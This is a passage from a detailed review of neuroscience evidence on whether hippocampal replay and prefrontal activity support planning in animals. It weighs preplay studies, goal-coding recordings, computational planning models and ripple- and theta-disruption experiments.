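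The coin picks A, and the experimenter goes back to the recording and finds that 50 of the 1,000 bursts, or 5%, match the order of the place fields on A. Six cells can fire in 720 orders, so if the order were random she would expect one or two matches. The result easily passes a shuffle test, as it should, because the network does contain that order. But the coin did not affect anything in the rat's brain during that hour, and if it had picked B, she would have found 50 other bursts in the same recording that matched B.

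The bursts match track A because the same connections produce both the bursts and, later, the place fields. The bursts would represent track A only if they depended on something the rat knew about it. For them to be a plan, the rat would also have to use the sequence to choose what to do.

Dragoi and Tonegawa concluded from a 2013 study of rats that the hippocampus could have firing sequences ready for at least 15 new spatial experiences, according to the Japanese research institute RIKEN. A stock that large would help explain why about 80% of the bursts of activity in their L-shaped track experiment matched neither the old track nor the new arm.

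Zhou and colleagues' detour was almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, since the rats had no way of knowing that it was coming. Sequences that matched the detour were about as common five or six hours beforehand as just before it.

A network also doesn't need a stored map to produce such matches. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay of novel environments* describes a simulated network with random connections, grouped into overlapping clusters. Given only simple input from landmarks, the network formed realistic place fields, and its spontaneous sequences correlated with place fields in environments it had not yet encountered. The modellers call these patterns "pluripotent" because each could come to represent many different experiences. An early review, *Ripples Make Waves*, describes priming the network to store something new as a far more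 plausible explanation of preplay than planning.

### Food on an arm the rat could see but not reach

To test for representation in the example, the experimenter could let the rat see both tracks from its box and put food on track A. If order 7 then became more frequent and order 12 did not, the bursts would depend on something the rat had learned. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment like this in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*.

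Four rats rested for at least an hour and then ran 20 laps on the stem of a T-shaped track. A barrier of wooden bars kept them out of the two arms but let them see through. The experimenter next put rice at the end of one arm, about a metre from the rat, and stood beside it to attract the rat's interest. After at least ten minutes, the rats rested for another hour or more. The experimenters removed the barrier only after this second rest. They then recorded place fields as the rats ran on both arms, which they needed to interpret the earlier bursts. They recorded 212 cells in all.

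| Rest period | Path | Bursts that matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rats had seen the track | Stem | 4.12% | 4.08% |
| Before the rats had seen the track | Arm that later had food | 4.74% | 4.56% |
| After the rats had seen the food | Arm with food | 7.37% | 4.86% |
| After the rats had seen the food | Arm without food | 4.41% | 4.22% |

The number of bursts matching an arm exceeded chance only for the arm with food, and only after the rats had seen the food. In the first few minutes after the food appeared, cells that would later have fields on that arm were also 1.78 times as active during bursts as cells that would later have fields on the other arm. This difference shrank over the following rest. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found that neither the number of cells nor their firing rates could explain the extra matches.

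This is much better evidence of representation than preplay of an unknown track, because the sequences depended on where the rat had seen food. But the effect is small. The 7.37% comes from 120 matches in 1,628 bursts, and chance alone would produce about 79 matches. So only about a third of the events counted as preplay are likely to be real, and nobody can tell which ones.

The original title of the paper by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues said that the hippocampus constructs "desired paths" through unexplored space. Reviewers for the journal *eLife*, which published their reports alongside the paper, considered this an overstatement. They pointed out that reverse sequences were as common as forward ones, whereas a representation of the route to the food should favour the forward direction. They also worried that the effect was small and that one rat had contributed only nine matching events.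 The journal initially rejected the paper. In response, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues changed the title and no longer tied the sequences directly to path planning. They also decoded the bursts from three of the rats with Bayes' rule and got nearly the same result, with 7.64% of bursts matching the arm with food and 4.78% matching the other arm.

The objection about direction is reasonable but not decisive. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus might simulate the way to the food with forward sequences and then use reverse sequences to learn the value of each step. Also, probably two-thirds of the matches occurred by chance, and chance matches run backwards as often as forwards, so they could hide a moderate forward bias among the real ones.

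The reviewers' other main objection was that the results contradicted Dragoi and Tonegawa's. If the place fields on any new track come from existing sequences, the stem and the arm without food should also have shown preplay in the first rest. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues replied that their more complicated track may have weakened the effect, and that preplay of the arm with food may have reduced preplay of the other arm.

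They also left open how the food affected preplay. The rats may have been simulating a trip to it. Or seeing the food may simply have caused one of the ready-made sequences to be linked to that arm first, as if order 7 became attached to track A while the rat was looking at it and then kept recurring at rest. Such a sequence would represent the arm without necessarily being part of a plan to go there. The rats' behaviour cannot settle the question because all four turned first towards the arm where they had seen the food when the barrier came down, so preplay could not be compared between rats that made different choices.

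## Goals and future steps in prefrontal cortex

A rat can head for food without mentally rehearsing the route first, as long as its brain keeps track of where it is going. Neural activity that represents the destination is called goal coding, and neuroscientists look for it mainly in the prefrontal cortex. It is easy to confuse with other activity. A cell may instead be holding the memory of a cue, such as a light that showed the animal where to go, firing in proportion to the expected reward, wherever that reward is, or helping to prepare the next movement.

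Suppose a rat is in a corridor with ten water wells in a row, and one of its prefrontal cells fires when it is at well 3 and about to run right to well 8. The experimenter can keep the same goal but change the route by starting the rat at well 10, so that it runs left to well 8. A cell that codes the goal should fire as before, but a cell that prepares a rightward run should not. The experimenter can also keep the direction but change the goal by having the rat run right from well 3 to well 6. The goal cell should then change its firing, while the movement cell should not.

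If all the wells give the same amount of water and no light or sound marks the correct one, neither expected reward nor memory of a cue can explain why prefrontal activity differs between goal wells. The rat's memory of where it last found water is harder to rule out, because the rat needs it to choose a goal. Mistakes help, because activity that matches the wrong well just before the rat runs there is not simply a record of where the water is.

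### Later steps of a path in monkeys and people

In 2006 Hajime Mushiake and colleagues reported an experiment that separated future steps from movements. Monkeys moved a cursor through a maze on a screen, one step at a time, by turning two handles, one in each hand. The experimenters varied which hand movement produced each cursor direction, so the same cursor step needed different movements on different trials. While the monkeys waited to start, neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex reflected the cursor's coming steps, including the later ones, rather than arm movements. In the primary motor cortex, most neurons reflected the arm movements.

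This is good evidence that the monkeys had a path in mind before the first step, and it rules out motor preparation as the explanation. It is weaker evidence of how they found the path, because a monkey that had memorized a set of paths could recall one and show the same activity.

In *The Neural Representation of Prospective Choice during Spatial Planning and Decisions* (Kaplan, King and colleagues, 2017), people had to find the shortest path through mazes that were new to them, so they could not rely on recall. Some mazes had one choice point and others had two. The lateral frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, responded only when the choice at the second point was demanding. This suggests that the region helps people think about later steps. But brain imaging averages activity over seconds and many thousands of cells, so it cannot show which places a person considered or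 in what order.

### A destination signal in orbitofrontal cortex

In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) trained rats on a two-metre track with ten wells, two of which gave water if the rat visited them in turn. After a rat made at least six correct choices in a row, the experimenters switched to a new pair of wells without any signal. They recorded 68 to 328 neurons per session from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, in four rats.

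A decoder could identify the well where a rat was licking, even when the decoder's training data excluded every approach to that well from the same direction. It was much less accurate when the rat ran past a well without stopping. The cells therefore marked places as destinations rather than simply tracking the rat's position, as place cells do.

Before each run, the signal switched from the rat's current well to its destination. The destination became detectable 1.1 seconds before the rat moved and remained so throughout the run. The switch was abrupt, without the wells in between being represented one after another as they would be in a hippocampal replay. On error trials, Basu and colleagues could decode the wrong well from activity at the start of the run as accurately as they could decode the right one on correct trials. The signal therefore follows the rat's choice, whether or not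 it is correct.

This finding is one of the clearest cases of goal coding in a rodent. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the rat could have chosen the well by a simple rule (go to the other well of the pair) and then held its choice in the orbitofrontal cortex. The track was also straight, so the rat had no route to work out.

The experimenters then disturbed the signal in three rats, using pulses of light that were strong enough to make orbitofrontal neurons fire but too weak to affect the rats' movement. The rats made more errors when six seconds of pulses began at the start of a run than when they began at the start of licking. The rats largely recovered on the next trial, so the pulses had not erased their memory of which wells gave water. Orbitofrontal activity at the start of a run therefore affects where the rat ends up.

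However, the pulses drove cells regardless of which well they represented, so Basu and colleagues did not test whether making the cells represent well 6 would send the rat there. The destination could already be decoded when the pulses began, so the rat may have chosen it and then lost track of it.

### Cells that fire a fixed number of goals ahead

A path with several goals gives researchers more future steps to look for. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained 13 mice on a grid of nine places. Water appeared at four of them in a fixed order, a, b, c, d, and then at a again. The mice learned up to 40 of these loops, one after another, each with water in different places.

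Experienced mice had learned that the goals formed a loop. On the first trial of a new task, after finding water at d, they went straight back to a more often than chance. They had never made that trip for water in the new task, so they could not have stored a value for it. They also returned to a more readily from d than from b or c, which shows that they were not just going back to a place where they had recently drunk. This is good behavioural evidence of model-based choice, although a mouse could do the same by following the rule "after four drinks, go back to the first place".

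El-Gaby and colleagues recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice. About 74% of the neurons encoded progress toward the next goal rather than which goal it was. Each fired at a particular stage of the trip, such as halfway or just before arrival, regardless of the goal's location or distance.

Some of these cells were also tied to one step of behaviour, such as drinking at place 1, and fired at a fixed distance from it, measured in goals. For example, a cell that fires three goals after the mouse drinks at place 1 will fire at place 7 if the water is at places 1, 9, 5 and 7, in that order, and at place 4 if the next task has water at 1, 3, 8 and 4. Many such cells, tied to different steps and firing at different distances, would together specify the whole loop at any moment.

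In a loop, past and future places are the same. A cell that fires three goals after place 1 also fires one goal before the mouse returns there, so its firing could reflect a memory of the last visit or a plan for the next one. El-Gaby and colleagues used the mice's variable behaviour to separate the two. After accounting for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials, they found that stronger firing at the cell's usual moment predicted a return to its linked place, even for places along the route that never gave water. Firing at other moments did not predict a return. The prediction reached up to tens of seconds ahead, too far for motor preparation to explain it.

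The effect was clear but modest, and it is a correlation. Frontal cells could reflect a plan that another part of the brain uses to steer the mouse. Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026), in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, found that the medial prefrontal cortex of mice encoded some features of a threat-avoidance task, but that the mice could learn and perform the task without its activity. Avoiding a threat is simpler than following a loop of four goals, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that a signal in the frontal cortex is not by itself evidence that the animal needs that signal.

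El-Gaby and colleagues also recorded during sleep and found that cells tied to the same step tended to fire together if they were close to each other in the loop. They did so as much in sleep before a task as in sleep after it. As with preplay, the connections seem to have been in place before the task, available for the next set of goals.

### Coordination with the hippocampus

If the prefrontal cortex holds the goal and the hippocampus holds the map, they should work together when an animal plans. In 2015 Hiroshi Ito and colleagues described a path by which goal information could reach the hippocampus. It runs from the medial prefrontal cortex through the nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus, to area CA1. Rats alternated left and right turns on a maze with a central stem, and all three regions had splitter cells, whose firing depended on the coming turn. Damaging the nucleus reuniens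 or silencing it with light made this dependence much weaker in CA1.

The silencing did not noticeably change the rats' choices, and they continued to alternate. Information in CA1 about the coming turn depends on this path, but the rats did not need that information to choose correctly. The task was easy, since rats can alternate without a hippocampus if there is no delay between runs. The experiment therefore does not show whether the path matters when the choice is harder.

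Justin Shin, Wenbo Tang and Shantanu Jadhav (2019) recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex while rats learned to alternate on a W-shaped track. They found that the two regions were better coordinated when replay showed the rat's next path, a result Gillespie and colleagues cite. Coordination was also better when replay showed the path the rat had just correctly taken than when it showed the alternative.

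The prefrontal cortex could therefore be the filter that replay would need to guide choice. But if the rat had already chosen the left arm, the activity of prefrontal cells encoding that choice would also match a replay of the left arm more closely, even if the replay did not influence the choice.

More recent work also finds that the two regions coordinate beyond simple alternation. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* links joint activity in CA1 and the medial orbitofrontal cortex to learning new goals. In *Formation of task representations and replay in mouse medial prefrontal cortex*, Shabani, Muysers and colleagues (2026) report replay in the frontal cortex of mice, so replay may not be confined to the hippocampus.

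### A network that learns when to imagine a path

Two computer models give different accounts of how the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus could plan. In the first, the prefrontal cortex prompts the hippocampus to generate imagined paths. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, by Kristopher Jensen, Guillaume Hennequin and Marcelo Mattar, describes a recurrent network of 100 units that moves around a grid of 16 places with walls between some of them. The network has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal and then return to it as often as possible, each time from a new starting point.

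At each moment, the network can either move or run a rollout. A rollout works as follows:

1. The network picks an imagined move, using the same probabilities as for a real one.
2. It predicts where that move would lead.
3. It repeats these steps from the imagined place, for up to eight moves or until it predicts that it has reached the goal.
4. The imagined path returns to the network as input, along with whether it reached the goal.

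This input changes the network's activity, which changes the probabilities of its next moves. The connections stay fixed after training. A rollout adds no new facts, because the network itself predicts both the map and the goal, but it lets the network make more use of what it has already learned.

A move takes 0.4 seconds and a rollout takes 0.12, or 30% as long. If a wrong turn wastes two moves, one there and one back, a rollout saves time on average when it has more than a 15% chance of preventing a wrong turn, since 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. The network learned when to use rollouts through millions of training rounds in different mazes, without any such rule built in, and ended up running one on about 30% of occasions.

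Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar compared the network with 94 people who played the same game online. People thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move from a new starting point. The network ran more rollouts in the same situations. They also found that the network's rollouts resembled replay in rats that had to find their way around movable barriers.

The match with human thinking times is informative because the network could use rollouts at any time or never. But the match does not show that people imagine one path after another, since almost any method of planning might take longer when the route is long. The resemblance to replay is less surprising, because the modellers designed rollouts to look like forward replay, as they say, and set the duration to suit. The model adds a precise account of how a replay could change a choice within a fraction of a second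 without changing the connections between neurons.

### A plan that settles all at once

The second model explains planning without imagined sequences. It builds on recordings like El-Gaby and colleagues', in which different groups of neurons represent different future steps at the same time. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose that the prefrontal cortex uses such groups to work out a plan as well as to remember one.

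Each cell in the model stands for a place at a future time, such as "at the end of the right arm in two steps". Cells for neighbouring places at successive times excite each other, because one path can include both. Cells for different places at the same time inhibit each other, because the animal cannot be in both. The network's inputs are the animal's current location and how much reward each place will offer at each future time. Its activity then settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor, that represents a whole path, so Jensen and colleagues call the model a spacetime attractor.

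The stable pattern satisfies this equation:

r(t, x) ∝ exp(βR(t, x)) × Σ r(t − 1, y) × Σ r(t + 1, z)

Here r(t, x) is the activity of the cell for being at place x in t steps, R(t, x) is the reward there at that time, and β sets the weight given to reward. The first sum covers every place y from which the animal can step to x, and the second covers every place z it can step to from x. A cell is active if its place is rewarding, can be reached in time, and leads somewhere good. The activity of all the cells for a given time adds up to 1.

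For example, a rat at the junction of a T-maze might plan two steps ahead. Its first step takes it partway along the left or right arm, its second takes it to the end of that arm, and it cannot turn back. Food worth 1 lies partway along the left arm, and food worth 3 lies at the end of the right arm. If each unit of reward doubles a cell's activity, the reward term is 2 for "left arm in one step", 8 for "end of the right arm in two steps", and 1 for the other two cells.

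The network starts without a preference. In each round, we update the cells for step 1 and then the cells for step 2. In round 1, the left arm gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the right arm gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the right arm has 33% of the activity for step 1. The end of the left arm then gets 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 and the end of the right arm gets 8 × 0.33 = 2.67, so the end of the right arm has 80% of the activity for step 2.

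| Round | Right arm in one step | End of right arm in two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 94% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 97% | 99.6% |

At first the network's activity favours going left, towards the nearer food. The step 2 cells then favour the end of the right arm, and they bias the step 1 cells towards the arm that leads there. The step 1 cells determine the rat's first move, so it goes right. (The real model changes its activity in much smaller increments.) Once the rat has moved, the activity shifts along by one step, so the rest of the plan is ready.

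The time label matters when rewards are available only at certain times. Suppose the food at the end of the right arm will disappear after one step. The reward input then goes to the cell for "end of the right arm in one step". The rat cannot get there that soon, so the network settles on the left arm. A successor representation could not account for the food's disappearance, because it stores how often the rat can expect to visit each place but not when.

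In this example, the network also overstates the probability of the right-hand path. The two paths have total weights of 2 and 8, so an exact calculation on these assumptions would give it 80%, but the network gives it almost 100% because the two groups of cells keep reinforcing each other. This helps the network commit to one path, but the network can also settle on the worse of two good paths if its activity starts close to that path. Jensen and colleagues note that the exact calculation would need three groups of neurons for each future step, whereas their model needs one. George (2026), in *Why belief propagation might be a better framework for planning*, favours belief propagation, the family of methods that includes the exact calculation.

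### What trained networks learned

Jensen and colleagues built the spacetime attractor by hand, so they also tested whether training would produce something similar. They trained recurrent networks of 800 units to choose the best next move on a 16-place grid. In the hardest task, every place had a random reward at each of six future steps. The training rewarded only the correct next move and did not require the networks to represent later moves.

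The networks nevertheless learned to represent where they would be at each future step. The connections between the groups of activity for successive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for other mazes. The researchers then pushed a network's activity towards one place on a slightly worse path. A weak push had no effect, but a strong one switched the whole plan to that path, including steps whose activity they had not pushed. The original plan returned when they stopped.

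Networks trained only on easier tasks, in which they had to reach a single still or moving goal, did not reliably develop such representations, so learning a task with several steps does not always produce an explicit plan. This result also suggests that many laboratory mazes, with one goal that stays put for a whole trial, may be too easy to make an animal plan this way even if it can.

In simulations, the spacetime attractor also handled moving rewards, while temporal-difference learning and the successor representation failed. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, as one reviewer pointed out, the simpler methods could also keep track of time if their states combined place and time, although they would then need more computation.

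### Do the reward inputs already contain the plan?

*eLife* published reviews alongside the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*. One reviewer objected that the network receives the reward for every place at every future time, and that working out these rewards should be part of planning. On this view, the input may already contain most of the plan, and the network may only be processing a sequence already there. The other reviewer asked how the brain would produce such signals and send each one to the right group of neurons.

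The final version deals with this mainly by limiting the claim. Jensen and colleagues define the problem as finding a good path when the rewards are known, and do not address how future rewards are estimated. They also point out that when a goal stays in one place, the cells for every future step receive the same reward input, so any difference between the steps of the plan must come from the animal's position and the connections between cells.

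This is a good answer to the first reviewer's suspicion about the network. In the T-maze, the input indicates that there is food at the end of the right arm, but the connections encode that the right arm leads there. In the hardest task, the input is 96 random numbers, one for each of 16 places at six times. It contains no path to read out, so the network has to find one.

The objection is stronger when applied to animals. A rat that knows where food will be at each future moment has already made some difficult predictions. The problem is worst when rewards depend on what the animal does, as when a door opens only after the animal has picked up a key, because the input then cannot be ready before the plan is. Jensen and colleagues suggest that cells for "at the key" could switch on cells for "through the door" at later times, but this is a proposed extension of the model.

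The reviewers also doubted that the network was an attractor, because its activity might depend on continuous input. Jensen and colleagues now state that the activity does depend on it. When they removed the reward input from the hand-built network after it had settled, the plan gave way to diffuse activity around the animal's location. The trained networks kept their plans during movement, even though the reward input had stopped. *eLife*'s editors called the evidence "solid" in the first version, with a reservation about the attractor, and "compelling" in their final assessment. Timothy Behrens, the senior author, is the journal's editor-in-chief, a competing interest declared in the paper.

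Both assessments concern the model. Nobody yet knows whether the brain works this way, and Jensen and colleagues write that existing recordings cannot settle the question. One prediction is that stimulating the neurons for a place three steps ahead should draw the animal there three steps later. This result would show that the neurons guide behaviour, but stimulating a remembered sequence would have the same effect, as the first version of the paper acknowledged. A better test of planning is whether the connections between groups of neurons follow the layout of the maze, because a network that only stores sequences does not need such connections.

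If the model is right, planning doesn't need a replayed sequence. The rats in Gillespie and colleagues' maze could have planned each choice in the prefrontal cortex while their hippocampus replayed old goals for some other purpose. Jensen and colleagues expect animals to plan quickly with the prefrontal network in familiar places and to search more slowly, perhaps through hippocampal sequences, in new ones. If so, blocking replay should impair choices most where the animal has not yet learned the layout.

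## What disrupting hippocampal activity does to choice

Recording hippocampal activity cannot show whether a rat's choices depend on it, so experimenters have cut ripples short within milliseconds of their onset, disturbed the theta rhythm and silenced large parts of the hippocampus. Many of these disruptions make rats choose worse on at least some tasks, but it is harder to tell whether they impair planning or something else that a good choice requires.

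Suppose a rat finds food in the right arm of a T-maze, waits in a box and then returns to the junction. It may turn the wrong way because it never learned where the food was, forgot during the wait (a working memory failure), could not retrieve the memory (a recall failure) or could not work out which turn leads to the food (a planning failure). The timing of the disruption narrows down the possible causes.

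| When the experimenter disrupts the activity | Losses that could explain a wrong turn |
|---|---|
| While the rat finds the food | Learning |
| During sleep after training | Consolidation of what it learned |
| During a short wait before the choice | Working memory, or planning done early |
| At the junction | Working memory, recall or planning |
| All the time | Any of these |

Disrupting hippocampal activity while a rat is at the junction can rule out a failure to learn as the cause of poor choices, but it can't show whether the disruption impaired recall or planning, because a rat that plans there also has to recall where the food is.

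### Interrupting ripples as they happen

A ripple lasts about a tenth of a second, so only a computer can detect one in time to interrupt it. In closed-loop disruption, the computer monitors the electrical signal in CA1 and triggers a pulse as soon as it detects a ripple. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) set the threshold at four to six standard deviations above the mean and required the signal to cross it at two or more recording sites. They sent the pulse to the ventral hippocampal commissure, a bundle of fibres that connects the two hippocampi. Such a pulse makes many hippocampal cells fire together and then fall silent. They adjusted its strength so that the silence lasted about 100 milliseconds, and the ripples ended within 25 milliseconds of their onset.

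The pulse might impair a rat for reasons unrelated to ripples. Jadhav and colleagues therefore gave other rats the same pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds after each detection, when the ripple was usually over. These rats received pulses at the same rate and in similar places, and their CA1 cells fell silent for about as long, but the pulses did not interrupt their ripples. If only the rats with immediate pulses do badly, the loss of the ripples is the likely cause.

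Experimenters first disrupted hippocampal ripples in rats at rest. *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009) and *Disruption of ripple-associated hippocampal activity during rest impairs spatial learning* (2010) both report that rats performed worse on a spatial task when ripples were disrupted during the rest periods after training. The rats were not making choices during the disruption, so the results suggest that ripples help consolidate memories.

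Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples while rats were awake and learning a W-shaped track. The rats earned milk by visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right, and so on. On inbound trips, from a side arm to the centre, a rat only needs to know where it is, but on outbound trips it must choose the side arm it did not visit last. Six rats had their ripples disrupted for eight days, four received delayed pulses, and four had no implant.

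Ripple disruption impaired performance only on outbound trips. The eight control rats began to choose reliably better than chance after 11 to 33 outbound trials. The six disrupted rats needed at least 46, and one never did so. Every disrupted rat also did worse on the last two days than every control rat. Only two of the 3,003 ways to divide 14 rats into groups of six and eight completely separate the best performers from the worst, so the probability of such a split by chance is about 0.0007. The rats' place fields remained stable, and their cells reactivated normally in the rest periods between runs, when the experimenters did not disrupt ripples.

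This is strong evidence that waking ripples matter for the outbound rule. Slow learning would explain most of the result, but probably not all of it. After the eight days, Jadhav and colleagues began disrupting ripples in three of the control rats, which had already learned the rule, and the rats' performance declined. This suggests that the rats also needed ripples to apply the rule, though three animals is a small sample.

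Jadhav and colleagues interpret the loss as one of spatial working memory. They suggest that replay carries information to the prefrontal cortex about past places and possible future ones. The task cannot separate these two contributions, because a rat that remembers the last arm can go to the other one without representing what lies there.

### Making ripples longer

In 2019 Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues reported the opposite manipulation, roughly doubling the length of ripples. They used optogenetics, giving CA1 cells a protein that makes them fire in response to light, and shone light on the cells for a tenth of a second whenever they detected a ripple. In control sessions, the light came 0.4 to 1 second after the ripple. The rats had to follow the same alternation rule on a similar maze, with a 20-second wait in the central arm before each outbound trip.

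Rats with longer ripples made more correct outbound choices than rats in either control condition (delayed light or no light), and reached 80% correct in fewer sessions. Their inbound trips did not change. When Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues used brief, strong light pulses to cut ripples short in five of the rats, outbound choices got worse.

An improvement in choice is in one respect better evidence than an impairment, because general damage to the hippocampus would not help a rat choose. The longer ripples also activated cells that had been silent in the first part of the ripple, many of them with place fields in the side arms. This extra firing may have been a fuller preview of the options, but it could equally have refreshed the rat's memory of its last trip, since it had recently been in one of those arms. The light did not determine which arm the cells represented, so the experiment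 does not show that representing an arm makes the rat choose it.

### Three tasks without an effect

In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) tested whether rats that already know a task's rules need waking ripples to remember and use new locations. They trained five rats on each of three tasks and disrupted ripples only after the rats had mastered the rules.

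In the first task, doors let the rat into four arms of an eight-armed maze, one after another. All eight doors then opened, and the rat had to visit the other four arms without a mistake. The set changed on every trial, so memories from earlier days didn't help. A rat that chose at random would succeed on one trial in 70 (4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5). In the second task, the rat had 25 trials each day to learn which four arms contained food. In the third, it had to learn the order in which to visit four arms each day.

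| Measure | Ripples disrupted | Delayed pulses | No pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvisited arms: share of trials without error | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Arms with food: share of last ten trials without error | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Arms with food: first trial after three correct in a row | 10.8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Order of arms: share of correct visits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Order of arms: share of five-visit runs without error | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

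None of the differences was significant, and the rats did not hesitate longer before choosing. Deceuninck and Kloosterman also checked whether rats without ripples had switched to an easier method on the second task, such as visiting the arms in clockwise order, and found no sign of it.

These results are evidence against a large role for ripples in learning new locations within a day, holding them in working memory or using them to choose, but weaker evidence against a small role. In the first task, the 99% confidence interval for the disrupted trials runs from 0.57 to 0.77, so a drop of ten percentage points remains possible. The experiment also had no positive control, meaning a task that the same disruption impaired in the same rats. Deceuninck and Kloosterman reply that when an earlier study from their laboratory used the same method after learning, it reduced rats' memory for places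 with large rewards.

One proposal is that waking ripples act slowly, over hours or days. On this view, Jadhav and colleagues' rats did badly because they were learning a new rule on a new maze. Another possibility is that rats need ripples for working memory only while a task is unfamiliar. This fits the three control rats that got worse when their ripples were disrupted, since they had been on the maze for only eight days.

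The experiment by Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues is harder to explain by a slow effect alone. They ran two sessions a day under different conditions, and the same rat did better in the session with longer ripples than in the other one that day. A benefit that built up over days should have carried over from one session to the other.

The null result is weaker evidence about planning than about memory. Each arm in the first two tasks was a single turn from the centre, so a rat that remembered the right arms had little left to work out. Igata and colleagues, however, gave rats a route to work out, and disrupting ripples did not noticeably delay the rats in finding it.

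### Replays that the detector misses

Disruption triggered by ripples misses the replays that occur without one, which made up a fifth of those Widloski and Foster found. Theta sequences and poor decoding do not explain these replays. The rats were almost motionless, and the replays lasted about 270 milliseconds on average and up to a second. Once Widloski and Foster had matched replays with and without ripples for the amount of firing, they could decode both equally well. The replays without ripples were also more common at the random wells, where the rat was about to return to Home from memory, than at Home. This makes them good candidates for guiding the next choice, if any replays do.

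Closed-loop disruption probably misses more than this fifth. Widloski and Foster counted ripples from two standard deviations above the mean, but Jadhav and colleagues triggered a pulse only at four to six, so they may have missed weaker ripples. They also allowed no second pulse within a quarter of a second of the first. Some replays span several ripples, so the later ripples in those replays may have been missed too.

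The pulse also arrives after the ripple has started. Deceuninck and Kloosterman's detector took about 37 milliseconds to respond, by which time a ripple of more than 100 milliseconds was typically a third over and a shorter one more than half over. A replay moving at twenty times running speed could already have reached the nearest part of the next arm.

The pulses used to disrupt ripples miss some of the replay, so a null result leaves open whether replay guides choice. A positive result is easier to interpret, because the pulses had an effect despite missing some replay.

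### Disturbing theta sequences

If ripples do not guide the next choice, theta sequences might. Experimenters can disturb these sequences through the medial septum, a region that helps set the pace of the theta rhythm. Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, used light to activate inhibitory cells there whenever a running rat's theta rhythm reached a certain phase. This weakened the rhythm within about 200 milliseconds. Place cells kept their place fields but fired in a less orderly sequence.

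The rats received this disturbance on about two-thirds of trials while learning the W-track. Four rats with the effective stimulation did worse than eight controls on outbound trips but performed normally on inbound trips. Replay during pauses was as frequent and as long as before and had similar content, so a loss of replay cannot explain the deficit.

The evidence that the order of firing changed is weaker than the evidence that behaviour changed. The change in relative timing was highly significant when Joshi and colleagues pooled all pairs of cells, but not significant (p = 0.15) when they accounted for many pairs coming from the same rat. They attribute the loss of significance to the small number of cells from some animals.

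Joshi and colleagues disturbed theta throughout learning, so the timing does not show whether the animals failed to learn the rule or failed to use it. They note, however, that cooling the septum, forcing theta to a higher frequency and scrambling it each impair animals on tasks they have already learned. In *Optogenetic frequency scrambling of hippocampal theta oscillations dissociates working memory retrieval*, scrambling theta did not change the strength, frequency or length of ripples in mice exploring an open field. The impairment on familiar tasks therefore seems to involve working memory or its retrieval, and not only learning.

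Rats perform worse on outbound trips when either ripples or theta is disrupted. One explanation is that they need both patterns, perhaps using theta sequences to form or retrieve a memory and ripples to maintain it. Another is that outbound trips are harder and fail first under any disturbance of the hippocampus. The rats given delayed pulses are evidence against the second explanation, since a disturbance of similar size did not impair their performance.

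Researchers disagree about whether replay depends on earlier theta sequences. In 2023, Liu, Todorova and colleagues used light to disturb the entorhinal cortex of running rats. This disrupted theta sequences and later replay, although the place cells remained active. The rats had trouble learning efficient routes between several food locations, but could still learn a simpler association with a context. However, in *Hippocampal cholecystokinin-expressing interneurons regulate temporal coding and contextual learning* (2024), Rangel Guerrero, Balueva and colleagues silenced certain inhibitory cells in the hippocampus. This disturbed the timing of place cells within the theta cycle, but replay still occurred in later sleep.

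The result of Liu, Todorova and colleagues bears more directly on planning than most, because the order of firing seems to matter for flexible routes but not for a simple association. However, the rats lost two kinds of sequence at once, during learning, so it is unclear which kind they needed, or when they needed it.

### Silencing the hippocampus in a two-step task

In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody reported an experiment designed to measure planning in rats. A rat first chose a left or right port, and its choice led to one of two reward ports, A or B. One choice led to A on 80% of trials and to B on the other 20%, while the other choice had the opposite odds. At any time, one reward port gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the better port changed without warning.

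Suppose left usually leads to port A and right usually leads to port B. The rat chooses left, happens to end up at B, and gets a reward. A rat that only repeats rewarded actions will choose left again, but one that uses its knowledge of where each choice usually leads will choose right, because right is the better way to reach B. If B now gives a reward 80% of the time, going right yields an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 rewards and going left only 0.32.

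Intact rats mostly made model-based choices. When Miller, Botvinick and Brody used the drug muscimol to silence the dorsal hippocampus (the upper part, where most place-cell recordings are made), the rats' choices showed less of this pattern, but the rats did not become more likely to repeat rewarded actions. This is among the most direct evidence that the hippocampus contributes to model-based choice, because a general loss of motivation or attention would not selectively reduce this pattern, and the task did not require the rats to navigate a maze.

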